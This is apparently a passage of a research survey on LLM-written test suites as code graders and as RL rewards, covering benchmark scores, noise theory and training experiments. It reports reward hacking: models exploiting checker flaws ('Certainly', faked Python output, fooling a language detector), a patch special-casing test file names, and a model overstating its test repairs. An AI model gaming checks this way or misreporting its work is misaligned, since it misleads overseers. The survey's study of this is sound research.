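In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start if its `default_bind` setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that reproduced the bug, failing on the buggy version and passing on the reference fix. But the test also required an error when the list of addresses was empty, which the bug report doesn't mention, so it rejected a correct patch. It also didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch labelled wrong. The report doesn't mention the order either, so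 this second mistake may be a fault in the label rather than in the test. Overall, the test accepted 49% of the correct patches and rejected 66% of the wrong ones.

The strictest score in *SWEPatchTest*, the joint validation rate (JVR), gives a suite credit for a task only if the suite reproduces the bug, accepts every correct patch and rejects every wrong one. The table gives results for five of the 12 agents tested, with the Youden index J calculated from the TPR and TNR.

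| Model | Reproduces the bug | TPR | TNR | J | JVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 0.39 | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 0.46 | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 0.53 | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 33.1% | 40.6% | 80.2% | 0.21 | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 49.6% | 61.7% | 84.7% | 0.46 | 5.2% |

The benchmark ranks agents by JVR, and GPT-5.6-sol scores highest, although its lead over the two Claude models is not statistically significant. GPT-5.6-sol also rejects half of the correct patches, while Claude Opus 5 is better at reproducing bugs and has a much higher J. J seems more useful for choosing a grader, because a suite that misjudges one patch in a hundred would be an excellent grader but gets no credit under JVR.

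Like verifier accuracy, JVR falls as the pools grow and is sensitive to wrong labels, so a JVR of 9% does not mean that 91% of the suites are useless.

The tasks are also harder than usual, because the researchers removed 230 on which a panel of test-writing agents consistently reproduced the bug. They had already removed 295 of the original 1,144 because of doubts about the official tests. Even so, a model that rejects a third or half of the correct patches is far from a dependable grader on such tasks. Results also vary by task source. GPT-5.6-sol accepted 79% of the correct patches on tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual and 34% on those from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks.

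These are the most recent scores among the benchmarks described here, but they do not include the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6-Astra, for example, supplied some of the patches but was not one of the 12 test writers. The 2025 results on the other benchmarks probably understate what models can do now.

### How scoring rules change the ranking

Suppose two models write tests for the leap-year program, and we score them on two incorrect programs. B1 leaves out the rule about centuries, and B2 leaves out the rule about 400.

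- Model P writes correct tests for 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000, and a faulty one, "2100 should give True".
- Model Q writes correct tests for 2023, 2024 and 1900.

One rule is to delete any test that fails on the reference solution and score the suite on the remaining tests. P loses its faulty test, and the other four reject both wrong programs, so P scores 100%. Q rejects only B1 and scores 50%. Another rule is to give a suite zero if any of its tests fails on the reference solution. P then scores 0% and Q still scores 50%, so Q ranks higher.

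The better rule depends on whether the person using the suite has a trusted reference solution. Someone who has one can easily delete P's faulty test and end up with the better suite. Without one, P's suite would reject every correct program. *SWEPatchTest* applies the stricter rule and runs each suite unchanged.

Benchmarks do not always make clear how they score incorrect tests. With one test per function on ULT, only 12.7% of the tests were correct on average, but the average line coverage was 36.2% and the average mutation score was 20.3%. If functions with an incorrect test had counted as zero, neither average could have exceeded 12.7%, so either incorrect tests received credit or the averages left out some functions. The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. In the experiment by Al-Ahmad and colleagues, DeepSeek Chat beat GPT-5.2 only when suites that failed to run were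 left out.

The number of tests can also reverse a result. These are the detection rates of two models on TestCase-Eval:

| Inputs allowed | GPT-4.1 | Codestral-22B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| 5 | 67.5% | 68.8% |
| 10 | 74.1% | 87.4% |
| 20 | 80.0% | 90.8% |

GPT-4.1 is clearly better with one input, but its later inputs add less, perhaps because they resemble the earlier ones. With 20 inputs, it misses more than twice as many wrong programs as Codestral. A single-input score is useful if each test takes a lot of time or compute to run. Codestral would have been the better choice for grading short programs, where running 20 tests takes little of either.

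Scores also rise when the model does not have to work out the expected outputs. On AtCoder problems with 50 tests each, Ma and colleagues measured a verifier accuracy of 11.3% when the model wrote complete tests and 23.4% when it supplied random inputs and a correct solution computed the outputs, though here too the two methods used different inputs. A model that chooses good inputs but often gets the expected outputs wrong would score much higher under the second method. That score is informative only for tasks that come with a correct solution.

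Removing equivalent mutants never reorders two suites for the same program, but it can change a ranking averaged over several programs. In this invented case, each of two programs has ten mutants, and five of the first program's mutants are equivalent:

| | Killed in program 1 | Killed in program 2 | Average score, all mutants | Average score, equivalent mutants removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5 | 4 | 45% | 70% |
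| Model Y | 2 | 8 | 50% | 60% |

X kills every mutant of program 1 that a valid test can kill, but when equivalent mutants are included, it scores only 50% on that program and lower than Y overall. Huang and colleagues define their mutation score over non-equivalent mutants, which is fairer but hard to apply in practice to thousands of functions.

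## How grading errors alter the reward in reinforcement learning

When a test suite supplies the reward, its grading errors affect what the model learns. The effect depends on the suite's TPR and TNR, and on whether the suite errs at random or gives the same wrong verdict every time it grades the same program.

### From error rates to advantages

Assume for now that the errors are random. Every correct program then has the same chance of passing, the TPR, and every wrong program has the same chance of passing, the false positive rate (FPR = 1 − TNR). Let c be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. If an accepted program earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, then

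expected reward = FPR + J × c

where J is the Youden index, which equals TPR − FPR. A wrong program earns FPR on average, and a correct one earns FPR + J, which is the TPR.

GRPO compares each reward with the mean of the group. If a share p of the programs is correct, the mean reward in a large group is FPR + J × p. Subtracting it gives

expected reward − group mean = J × (c − p)

The constant FPR cancels out. A perfect suite would give c − p, so random errors simply multiply the signal by J.

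GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the suite accepts a share a of all programs, where a = FPR + J × p, the standard deviation is √(a × (1 − a)). The gap between the average advantage of correct programs and that of wrong ones is therefore

gap = J / √(a × (1 − a))

Here are the results for a suite with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.70 when 20% of the programs are correct:

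| | Perfect suite | TPR 0.95, TNR 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.65 |
| Mean reward | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Standard deviation | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average advantage of a correct program | +2.00 | +1.05 |
| Average advantage of a wrong program | −0.50 | −0.26 |
| Gap | 2.50 | 1.31 |

Multiplying by J alone would reduce the gap from 2.5 to about 1.6. It falls further, to 1.3, because the false positives also make the rewards more variable.

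These figures are averages over many attempts. In any one group, every accepted program gets the same advantage of about +1.15, and more than half of the accepted programs are wrong. The model can still learn because this suite rejects wrong programs much more often than correct ones.

### When J is zero or negative

If J is 0, individual programs can still get large advantages, but these are unrelated to correctness, so training changes the model without making it systematically better or worse.

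If J is negative, training makes the model worse, and a single faulty test can make it negative. For example, adding the test "1900 should give True" to suite S makes it reject every correct program but still accept the incorrect program B1, so its J is negative if the model ever writes B1.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same gap and use it to predict how p, the share of correct programs, changes during training. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of correct program and one kind of wrong program,

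rate of change of p = learning rate × gap × [p × (1 − p)]²

One factor of p × (1 − p) reflects how often the model produces both kinds of program, and the other reflects how easily its probabilities change. The model therefore learns slowly from tasks it almost always or almost never solves, and it learns nothing from tasks it never solves.

Only J can make the right-hand side negative. According to this theory, any positive J eventually leads to perfect accuracy, and errors only slow training. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate" and estimate that training takes roughly twice as long with a J of 0.5 as with a perfect grader. The result assumes unlimited training with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, their equations predict that training settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so random errors also make the final model worse.

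### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the verdicts of the problems' test suites as correct, then flipped some at random. They did five runs per setting, each lasting 1,410 steps and using groups of eight programs. Before training, the model solved about 13% of the 594 validation problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
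|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was 0, and collapsed when J was negative. The runs ended while the noisier ones were still behind, so they do not show whether noise only slows learning.

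The collapse was also surprisingly fast for a J of only −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers. Their software gave zero reward to answers over the length limit, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much less damage. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and the reward was the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result in randomly selected groups of 16 programs, making a new selection each time the model returned to a problem. Inverting a share x of the groups gives J = 1 − 2x. The table shows the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems, using the best score from each run.

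| Share of groups inverted | J | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 90.0% |
| 15% | 0.7 | 89.2% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 89.6% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 88.0% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 81.7% |
| 50% | 0.0 | 59.9% |

Each of these noise levels had four runs. The loss at 15% was 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 1.0. Even at 50%, the model did better than before training, when it passed 48.7% of the tests. One likely reason is that answers without any code kept a fixed penalty, so the model could still learn to answer in the right format. Choosing each run's best score also raises the reported results.

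Inverting whole groups is a fairly mild kind of noise. When Plesner and colleagues inverted 10% of whole groups, the score was 89.4%. It was 86.4% when they inverted all the results of 10% of individual programs, and 85.4% when they inverted 10% of individual test results, although J is 0.8 in all three cases.

Part of the reason may lie in problems that the model has already mastered. If all 16 programs are correct, inverting the whole group's rewards leaves them equal, so it has no effect. If each reward is instead inverted independently with a 10% chance, 81% of such groups get at least one false negative. When there is just one, that correct program gets an advantage of about −3.9.

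Tolerance of noise also depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors in RLVR. In one of them, *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards inverted on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% inverted, although J was still 0.4, at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

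### Errors that repeat

Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that when a real test suite accepts a wrong program, it accepts that program every time, so the error is not random and does not average out over training.

Suppose 20% of a model's leap-year programs are correct, 24% are B1 and 56% return False for every year. Suite S accepts the correct programs and B1 and rejects the rest. It accepts 24 of every 80 wrong programs, so its FPR is 30% and its J is 0.70. If these errors were spread randomly over the wrong programs, B1 would earn an average reward of 0.30 and gradually disappear. But S always gives B1 a reward of 1, the same as a correct program, so training encourages both.

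As the programs that always return False become rarer, B1 makes up a growing share of the wrong programs, so the FPR approaches 100% and J approaches 0, although the suite has not changed. Once the model writes only programs that S accepts, all rewards are equal and training on this task stops. The model may still write B1 about half the time. The theory of Rad and colleagues also predicts that, among programs with the same reward, the one most common at the start (here, B1) eventually replaces the others.

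In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer exactly, and introduced errors into the checker. With an accurate checker, both models improved from about 20% correct answers to about 90%.

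Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Systematic false positives did more lasting damage:

- **Nearly right answers.** The checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer, and accuracy stopped improving.
- **The word "Certainly".** The checker accepted any answer containing this word. The model learned to begin with it and otherwise did mostly correct arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker.
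- **The word "python".** The model learned to write Python-like code and then make up its output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words by their conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the word would get from an accurate checker. If training rewards a common habit whose conditional advantage is negative, the model learns to answer badly and its accuracy collapses. Accuracy usually just levels off when the rewarded habit has a positive conditional advantage, because the habit is compatible with correct answers. Rare habits with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they did much harm.

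The initial error rate poorly predicted the models' final accuracy. In one experiment, the checker accepted nearly right answers in only one direction, either too high or too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models ended up less accurate than when it accepted errors in both directions. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors pushed the models towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

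These experiments used artificial errors on arithmetic, so they show what repeated errors can do rather than what the errors in a typical test suite do. Zhang trained small models on a real suite with many false positives and found little effect on the models' accuracy on new problems. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the wider literature that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. False positives that a model can learn to trigger may cause a plateau or a collapse, while random errors mostly slow learning. Systematic errors that the model cannot exploit tend to do limited or gradual damage.

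The evidence for this conclusion is still narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, because the rates can change as the model learns.

### Whether false positives or false negatives do more harm

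With random errors, the answer depends partly on how often the model succeeds. False positives and false negatives reduce J equally, but they have different effects on the standard deviation. The table compares two suites that both have a J of 0.65:

| | Gap when 20% of programs are correct | Gap when 80% of programs are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly false positives (TPR 0.95, TNR 0.70) | 1.31 | 1.69 |
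| Mostly false negatives (TPR 0.70, TNR 0.95) | 1.69 | 1.31 |

False positives therefore weaken the signal more when most programs are wrong, and false negatives weaken it more when most are correct.

This fits the results of Rad and colleagues at a J of 0.3, where the model was solving less than a fifth of the problems and did slightly better with only false negatives (16.0%) than with only false positives (14.6%). At the model's starting accuracy, the formula gives a gap of about 1.55 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. For groups of eight, the two gaps are much closer, at roughly 0.75 and 0.60, because so many false negatives leave most groups with no accepted program.

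Rad and colleagues also calculate how fast the remaining error falls late in training, when the model is nearly always right. The error falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives but only 1/t with them, where t is the training time. They cite this as support for their finding that false negatives do less harm, but it suggests that false negatives do more harm at this stage.

There is also direct evidence that false negatives can be worse than false positives. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell faster when they added random false negatives than when they added random false positives. Generating more answers per problem did not close the gap with noise-free training. This is evidence against relying on extra computation to make up for grading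 errors, although the experiments did not test longer training.

False negatives are especially harmful on hard tasks because they can remove the only successes. If a model solves a task 5% of the time and writes eight programs, 34% of groups contain a correct one. If the suite rejects half of the correct programs and all the wrong ones, only 18% of groups contain an accepted program. In the other groups, every program gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. *TinyV* (2025) makes this argument about mathematics, where simple checkers often reject right answers written in an unexpected form. According to Gupta and Joshi, 38.5% of the rejected answers in its audit were correct, and fixing these errors raised the final score from 51.8% to 54.5%. But such checkers rarely accept wrong answers, so the study provides little evidence about which type of error is worse.

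Systematic false positives seem more dangerous than systematic false negatives if the model can learn to exploit them. A model can often learn to avoid false negatives. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker reject every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo added repetitive words that fooled the language detector.

Plesner and colleagues also found signs that false positives do more harm than false negatives when they replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Both judges recognised over 90% of passing results, but the smaller one accepted much more faulty code. Training reached 70.4% with the smaller judge and 87.1% with the larger one, with only one run for each. Their attempt to vary the two error rates separately did not settle the question. For each group of programs, they decided at random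 whether to turn all passes into failures and, separately, whether to turn all failures into passes. Either change alone gives every program in the group the same reward, so the two types of error have the same effect on training.

A model cannot always avoid a false negative. If a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, the model may never guess it and so get no reward even when it solves the task. Test suites written by language models often produce false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of model-written tests intended to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference patch.

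The advice for building graders therefore differs. Plesner and colleagues recommend high precision, even if the grader rejects more correct programs, while the theory of Rad and colleagues favours a high J. Precision seems the better priority when the suite already accepts many of the model's correct programs, since training can then do without some of them. On hard tasks with few successes, a suite that gains precision by rejecting most correct programs may leave too little reward to learn from.

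## Training runs that compare weaker and stronger test suites

Experiments that flip rewards or alter checkers show how grading errors can affect a model. To measure how much a better test suite helps in practice, researchers train copies of one model and grade them with real test suites of different quality. Differences in the results are hard to attribute to test quality alone, because a stronger suite often comes with more tests, different problems or a new reward formula, and a single training run can end a few points higher or lower by chance.

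### Contest problems

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 contest problems, in two runs with identical settings. One run used their own tests, called HardTests, and the other used the tests for the same problems from TACO. TACO is an older dataset in which a language model wrote the test inputs directly. From each run they took the checkpoint with the highest validation reward in the first 100 steps and scored it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

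| Model | Single answers that are correct | Problems solved at least once in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

When each model had ten attempts per problem, the one trained with HardTests solved eight more problems than the one trained with TACO. With one attempt, the gap between them was 2.5 points, and the HardTests model improved on the untrained model by less than one point. Each model appears to come from a single training run by He and colleagues.

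Another of their experiments suggests how much single runs vary. They fine-tuned the same model on its own correct answers, its wrong answers, or a random mixture of the two. The share of correct single answers was 36.0% after training on correct answers, 34.0% after wrong ones and 32.8% after the mixture. If only the quality of the answers mattered, the mixture should have scored between the other two, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence.

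On programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, HardTests was stricter than TACO, with a precision of 79% against 61%, but it also rejected fewer correct programs (8% against 21%). Either improvement could have helped the model. On programs written by people, HardTests had slightly lower precision than TACO (79% against 81%), and Zhou and colleagues found the two almost equal on their own pool of human submissions. Slow programs may explain part of the difference between the results on model-written and human-written programs, because HardTests includes larger inputs that expose them. They make up 30.0% of the wrong programs by the three models that He and colleagues tested, but 14.9% of the wrong programs by people.

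Wang and colleagues compared CodeContests+ with the original CodeContests tests on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, after fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. They trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and averaged scores over 15 answers per LiveCodeBench problem. Replacing the original tests with the stronger CodeContests+ tests raised the score from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. They report one score per arm, with no spread between runs.

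The two arms may also have used different problems. The paper describes an identical set in one passage, but in another it describes the CodeContests+ arm as using only problems on which the new tests had a TPR and a TNR of at least 90%. This matters because the original tests reject nearly all correct programs on over 4,000 problems. DAPO skips groups of answers that all get the same reward, so these problems would rarely mislead the model but would leave it fewer tasks to learn from. The gain may therefore come mostly from tests that accept correct programs.

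*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* compares test suites more evenly, using the same problems and about 40 tests per problem in every arm. Its method, RobustTests, prompts a model for nearly correct programs, writes tests that break them, and keeps tests that fail different sets of these programs. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems that it solved in 20% to 90% of attempts.

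| Tests | Reward | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly by a model | all or nothing | 65.75% |
| HardTests method | all or nothing | 65.25% |
| CodeContests+ | all or nothing | 65.41% |
| CodeContests-O | all or nothing | 66.21% |
| RobustTests | all or nothing | 67.84% |
| RobustTests | partial credit | 68.39% |

The reported gain of 3 points over CodeContests+ comes from both better tests and a different reward, which gives a program a little credit for passing some of the tests. When both training runs use the same all-or-nothing reward, the gain is 2.4 points. Partial credit also raised the score from training with the CodeContests+ tests, to 66.30%.

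HardTests and CodeContests+ did no better here than tests that a model wrote directly, although both seemed to help in the earlier experiments. The cap of 40 tests may have weakened them, and the HardTests arm is a reimplementation. The result could also be due to chance, since each figure again seems to come from one run.

RobustTests still contains faulty tests. The researchers inspected tests that had passed their validator and found that about 10% were invalid, or roughly four in a suite of 40. If these were spread evenly, nearly every suite would contain at least one, and an all-or-nothing reward would reject many correct programs. Faulty tests may also explain why partial credit helped more without the validator, adding 1.2 points instead of 0.6.

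The researchers also propose predicting a suite's training value from how much its tests differ in which programs they catch from a pool of faulty ones. Training with more varied suites did produce better models, but RobustTests selects its tests for this variety, and there are too few suites to show that the measure works in general.

### Tests from three generators

A model can also learn from tests that no reference solution has checked. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a small code writer, Qwen2.5-3B, in three separate runs, each with rewards from a different test generator. The generators were ATGEN, which they had trained by reinforcement learning; UTGen, an earlier generator fine-tuned on examples; and Qwen2.5-7B with an ordinary prompt. The code writer trained with ATGEN's tests did best on problems from both APPS and Codeforces.

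The generators differ greatly in how often they predict the right output. The table gives their results on a separate set of wrong programs. A test exposes a wrong program if the test's expected output is right and the program fails the test.

| Test generator | Tests with the right expected output | Tests that expose the wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| ATGEN | 74.4% | 37.0% |
| UTGen | 31.8% | 16.2% |
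| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 26.6% | 14.4% |

The percentages in the last column limit how well the reward can separate correct programs from wrong ones. Suppose each input has only one right answer and the reward is the share of tests passed. A correct program then passes exactly the tests with the right expected output, which make up 26.6% of Qwen's tests. A wrong program passes the same tests except those that expose it, which average 14.4% of all Qwen's tests, plus any faulty tests whose expected output matches its own. The average gap in reward is therefore at most 14.4 percentage points with Qwen's tests and 37.0 with ATGEN's.

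The training curves fit this account. The total reward is the average of the share of tests passed and two formatting scores. With Qwen's tests, the reward levelled off at about 0.7, so if the model earned full marks for formatting, its programs were passing only about 10% of the tests.

None of the three arms used human-written tests, so the experiment does not establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that generated tests can replace them in training. It shows that ATGEN is a better source of reward than two generators whose tests are mostly wrong. ATGEN learned to write tests on problems from APPS and Codeforces, so its advantage may be smaller on unfamiliar problems.

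### The leaky-suite experiment

The most careful comparison is Zhang's study of leaky suites, meaning suites that accept wrong programs. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and the rule for judging them before seeing the results. The tasks come from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. One arm used the original tests, averaging 3.1 per task, and the other used the extra tests from MBPP+, averaging 105.4. In both arms, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, using the same five random seeds. Zhang then repeated the design with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

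The extra tests replaced the original ones instead of adding to them, so the supposedly stronger suite could have accepted some wrong programs that the original tests catch. Only 1.4% of the programs it rewarded failed the original tests.

Zhang scored both arms with extra tests on 292 new problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+. The arm trained with the stronger suite scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The data ruled out a gap of 1.5 points or more, which was the criterion Zhang had set in advance for calling the effect small. The average gap in the other two model families also met this criterion.

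However, training did not improve either arm much. Scores rose by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. The experiment rules out a large absolute loss from weak tests, but the interval includes a gap of 0.7 points, which would be about a third of the improvement.

The arm trained with the leaky suite earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but there was almost no difference in ability on new problems. About 15% of the programs that the leaky suite rewarded failed the extra tests. Someone who watched only the training reward would have thought this arm was learning considerably more.

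A program can fail an extra test without being wrong. Zhang's audit classified all 2,821 of these false positives from the Qwen runs and found that the code was wrong in 47.57% of them, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. Most of the others failed for reasons such as invalid inputs, time limits, different conventions or mistakes in the extra tests. The first version of the audit rules put the share of wrong code at 68.84%, and it fell as later versions covered more of these causes. The share was 45.37% for DeepSeek-Coder and 62.78% for Llama, where the audit was less thorough.

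The stronger suite therefore has many errors of its own. It removed false positives but added false negatives. The final models were also scored with the same kind of tests. Extra tests with fewer errors might have shown a larger benefit.

### Why the false positives did so little harm

Training seems to have rewarded mistakes that the models already made, without teaching them to make more. The share of false positives among the Qwen model's rewarded programs was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang examined 11 tasks with persistent false positives. Among the programs that only the weak suite accepted, those from untrained models gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as those from trained models on 9 of the 11 tasks. A search for deliberate tricks found none.

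Training still rewarded these mistakes. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so GRPO encouraged only wrong code. In groups with both false positives and correct programs, the two earned the same reward, as B1 and the correct program do under suite S.

Zhang also did new 800-step training runs with the DeepSeek and Llama models, using three seeds per arm. The share of false positives again did not grow. This is fairly good evidence for DeepSeek, but the Llama runs varied so much that a rise of four percentage points would probably not have shown.

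A small average effect could hide damage on particular kinds of problem. On 47 new problems where the original MBPP tests were leaky, the Qwen model trained with the stronger suite scored 1.60 points higher than the one trained with the weaker suite. With DeepSeek, the model trained with the stronger suite scored 1.39 points lower, so there is no consistent pattern.

### Finding the leaks before training

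Zhang could predict which tasks would reward wrong programs with a simple audit. Before training, the untrained model writes 16 programs for each task, and both suites grade them:

leakiness of a task = programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra tests / programs that pass the original tests

Suppose 12 of 16 leap-year programs pass suite S, and 6 of those 12 are copies of B1. If the extra tests include the year 1900, all 6 copies fail, and the task's leakiness is 50%.

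Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between leakiness and the later share of false positives among rewarded programs was 0.80. It was 0.79 after controlling for difficulty, and 0.81 and 0.70 in the other two model families. On the 77 training tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) likewise recommends testing a reward program on deliberately wrong answers before training starts.

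The audit can miss leaks, especially on hard tasks. If only one of the 16 programs passes the original tests and that program is correct, the measured leakiness is zero, even if those tests would accept many wrong programs. Programs written during training later exposed leaks in 74 tasks where the audit had found none. The audit also needs a second, stronger suite, and it counts a leak whenever that suite wrongly rejects a program that passed the original tests.

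Anyone who has such a suite could simply train on it, so the audit is more useful for deciding where to direct human effort. False positives were concentrated in a few tasks, and Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst of the 250 suites would remove about half of these errors. For some of those tasks, the tests that need repair are the extra ones.

### How many real suites accept wrong patches

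Zhang's experiment followed up Rajan's audit, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026). The claim that about 25% to 28.5% of tasks accept a wrong patch comes from the audit's first version, published in June 2026. The figures came from 49 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 16 in R2E-Gym, a collection made for training. For each task, a language model saw the issue, the tests and part of the reference fix, then tried to write a patch that passed the tests without solving the issue.

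Rajan has since lowered the estimate to 22.4% for SWE-bench Verified and between 2 and 4 of the 16 tasks for R2E-Gym. On three of the SWE-bench tasks, the supposed exploit was the correct fix. The new version runs each passing patch alongside the reference fix and counts it only if the two behave differently. One of the counted patches applied security settings only to the exact file names in the tests. Some of the other differences may be harmless, and only 8.2% of the tasks accepted a patch that differed on an input described in the issue.

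The rate also depends on which model searches for weaknesses. The 22.4% figure came from Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found passing patches with different behaviour on an average of 57.8% of the same tasks, or 32.0% without access to the reference fix.

Agents that are not told to cheat exploit these gaps much less often. Rajan also checked patches from such agents that other researchers had kept as training data because they passed the tests. Models reviewing the evidence judged 6.9% of 873 patches in one collection to be wrong fixes, 5.4% of 485 in another and 2.3% of 384 in a third. No person labelled these cases, and the figures probably miss some errors.

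The audit measured the test suites, not the effect of training on them. It does show that attempts to strengthen a suite can fail. A model claimed to have repaired the tests for seven of eight weak tasks, but running the new tests confirmed only one repair.

### Software repositories

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of grading error on larger programming tasks. They examined SWE-Gym, a training collection of real issues from Python projects. Two language models looked for over-specified tests, then wrote alternative fixes to check whether the tests rejected them. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged had a test that rejected correct fixes.

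The researchers trained the model Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks, with three seeds and 80 steps each. One set had the original tasks and another had tasks that passed the audit. A third added new tests to the audited tasks to catch wrong patches. The fourth replaced the tasks in the original set that the untrained model never solved, a common filter that requires far fewer resources. The table shows the share of attempts that solved new tasks.

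| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks instead of the original ones added 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. Averaged over both benchmarks, all three runs on audited tasks improved more than any of the three runs on original tasks, which would happen by chance about one time in 20. The two task sets were the same size and about equally difficult, but they shared only 314 tasks, so the gain could come from removing misleading rewards, from including more hard tasks that the model could eventually solve, or both.

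Replacing tasks that the model never solved did not help in the same way. Many of those tasks had faulty tests, but they hardly affected training because every attempt scored zero. The harmful tasks were those the model sometimes solved. One issue asked for a warning about an outdated feature without specifying the warning's wording, but the test required one exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence passed. GRPO then reinforced guessing or remembering the wording.

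The extra tests against wrong patches made no detectable difference to the trained model. They lowered the reward by about 13 points on the tasks that received them, but patches from the runs without the extra tests lost about as much when the researchers regraded them with those tests. Training barely changed how often the model wrote patches that could pass. As in the MBPP experiment, stricter tests corrected the reward much more than they improved the model.

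This is weak evidence that false positives are harmless. Zhang and colleagues report that 26.1% of the passing patches on the audited tasks were wrong, but the new tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample. The final benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so they could not show whether the model had learned to write fewer wrong patches. The researchers also cite Arctic-SWE, which reports a gain from stronger tests on 4,889 tasks, though the result comes from single runs.

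### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that a "stronger" suite can correct different mistakes.

| Comparison | Errors that the better tests mainly reduce | Runs per arm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests and TACO | both kinds | apparently 1 | 2.5 |
| CodeContests+ and CodeContests | mostly false negatives | one score given | 0.7 to 2.6 |
| RobustTests and CodeContests+, same reward | mostly false positives | one score given | 2.4 |
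| MBPP+ and MBPP | false positives | 5 | 0.2 |
| SWE-Gym, audited and original | false negatives | 3 | 2.4 and 2.7 |
| SWE-Gym, with and without extra tests | false positives | 3 | −0.1 and 1.1 |

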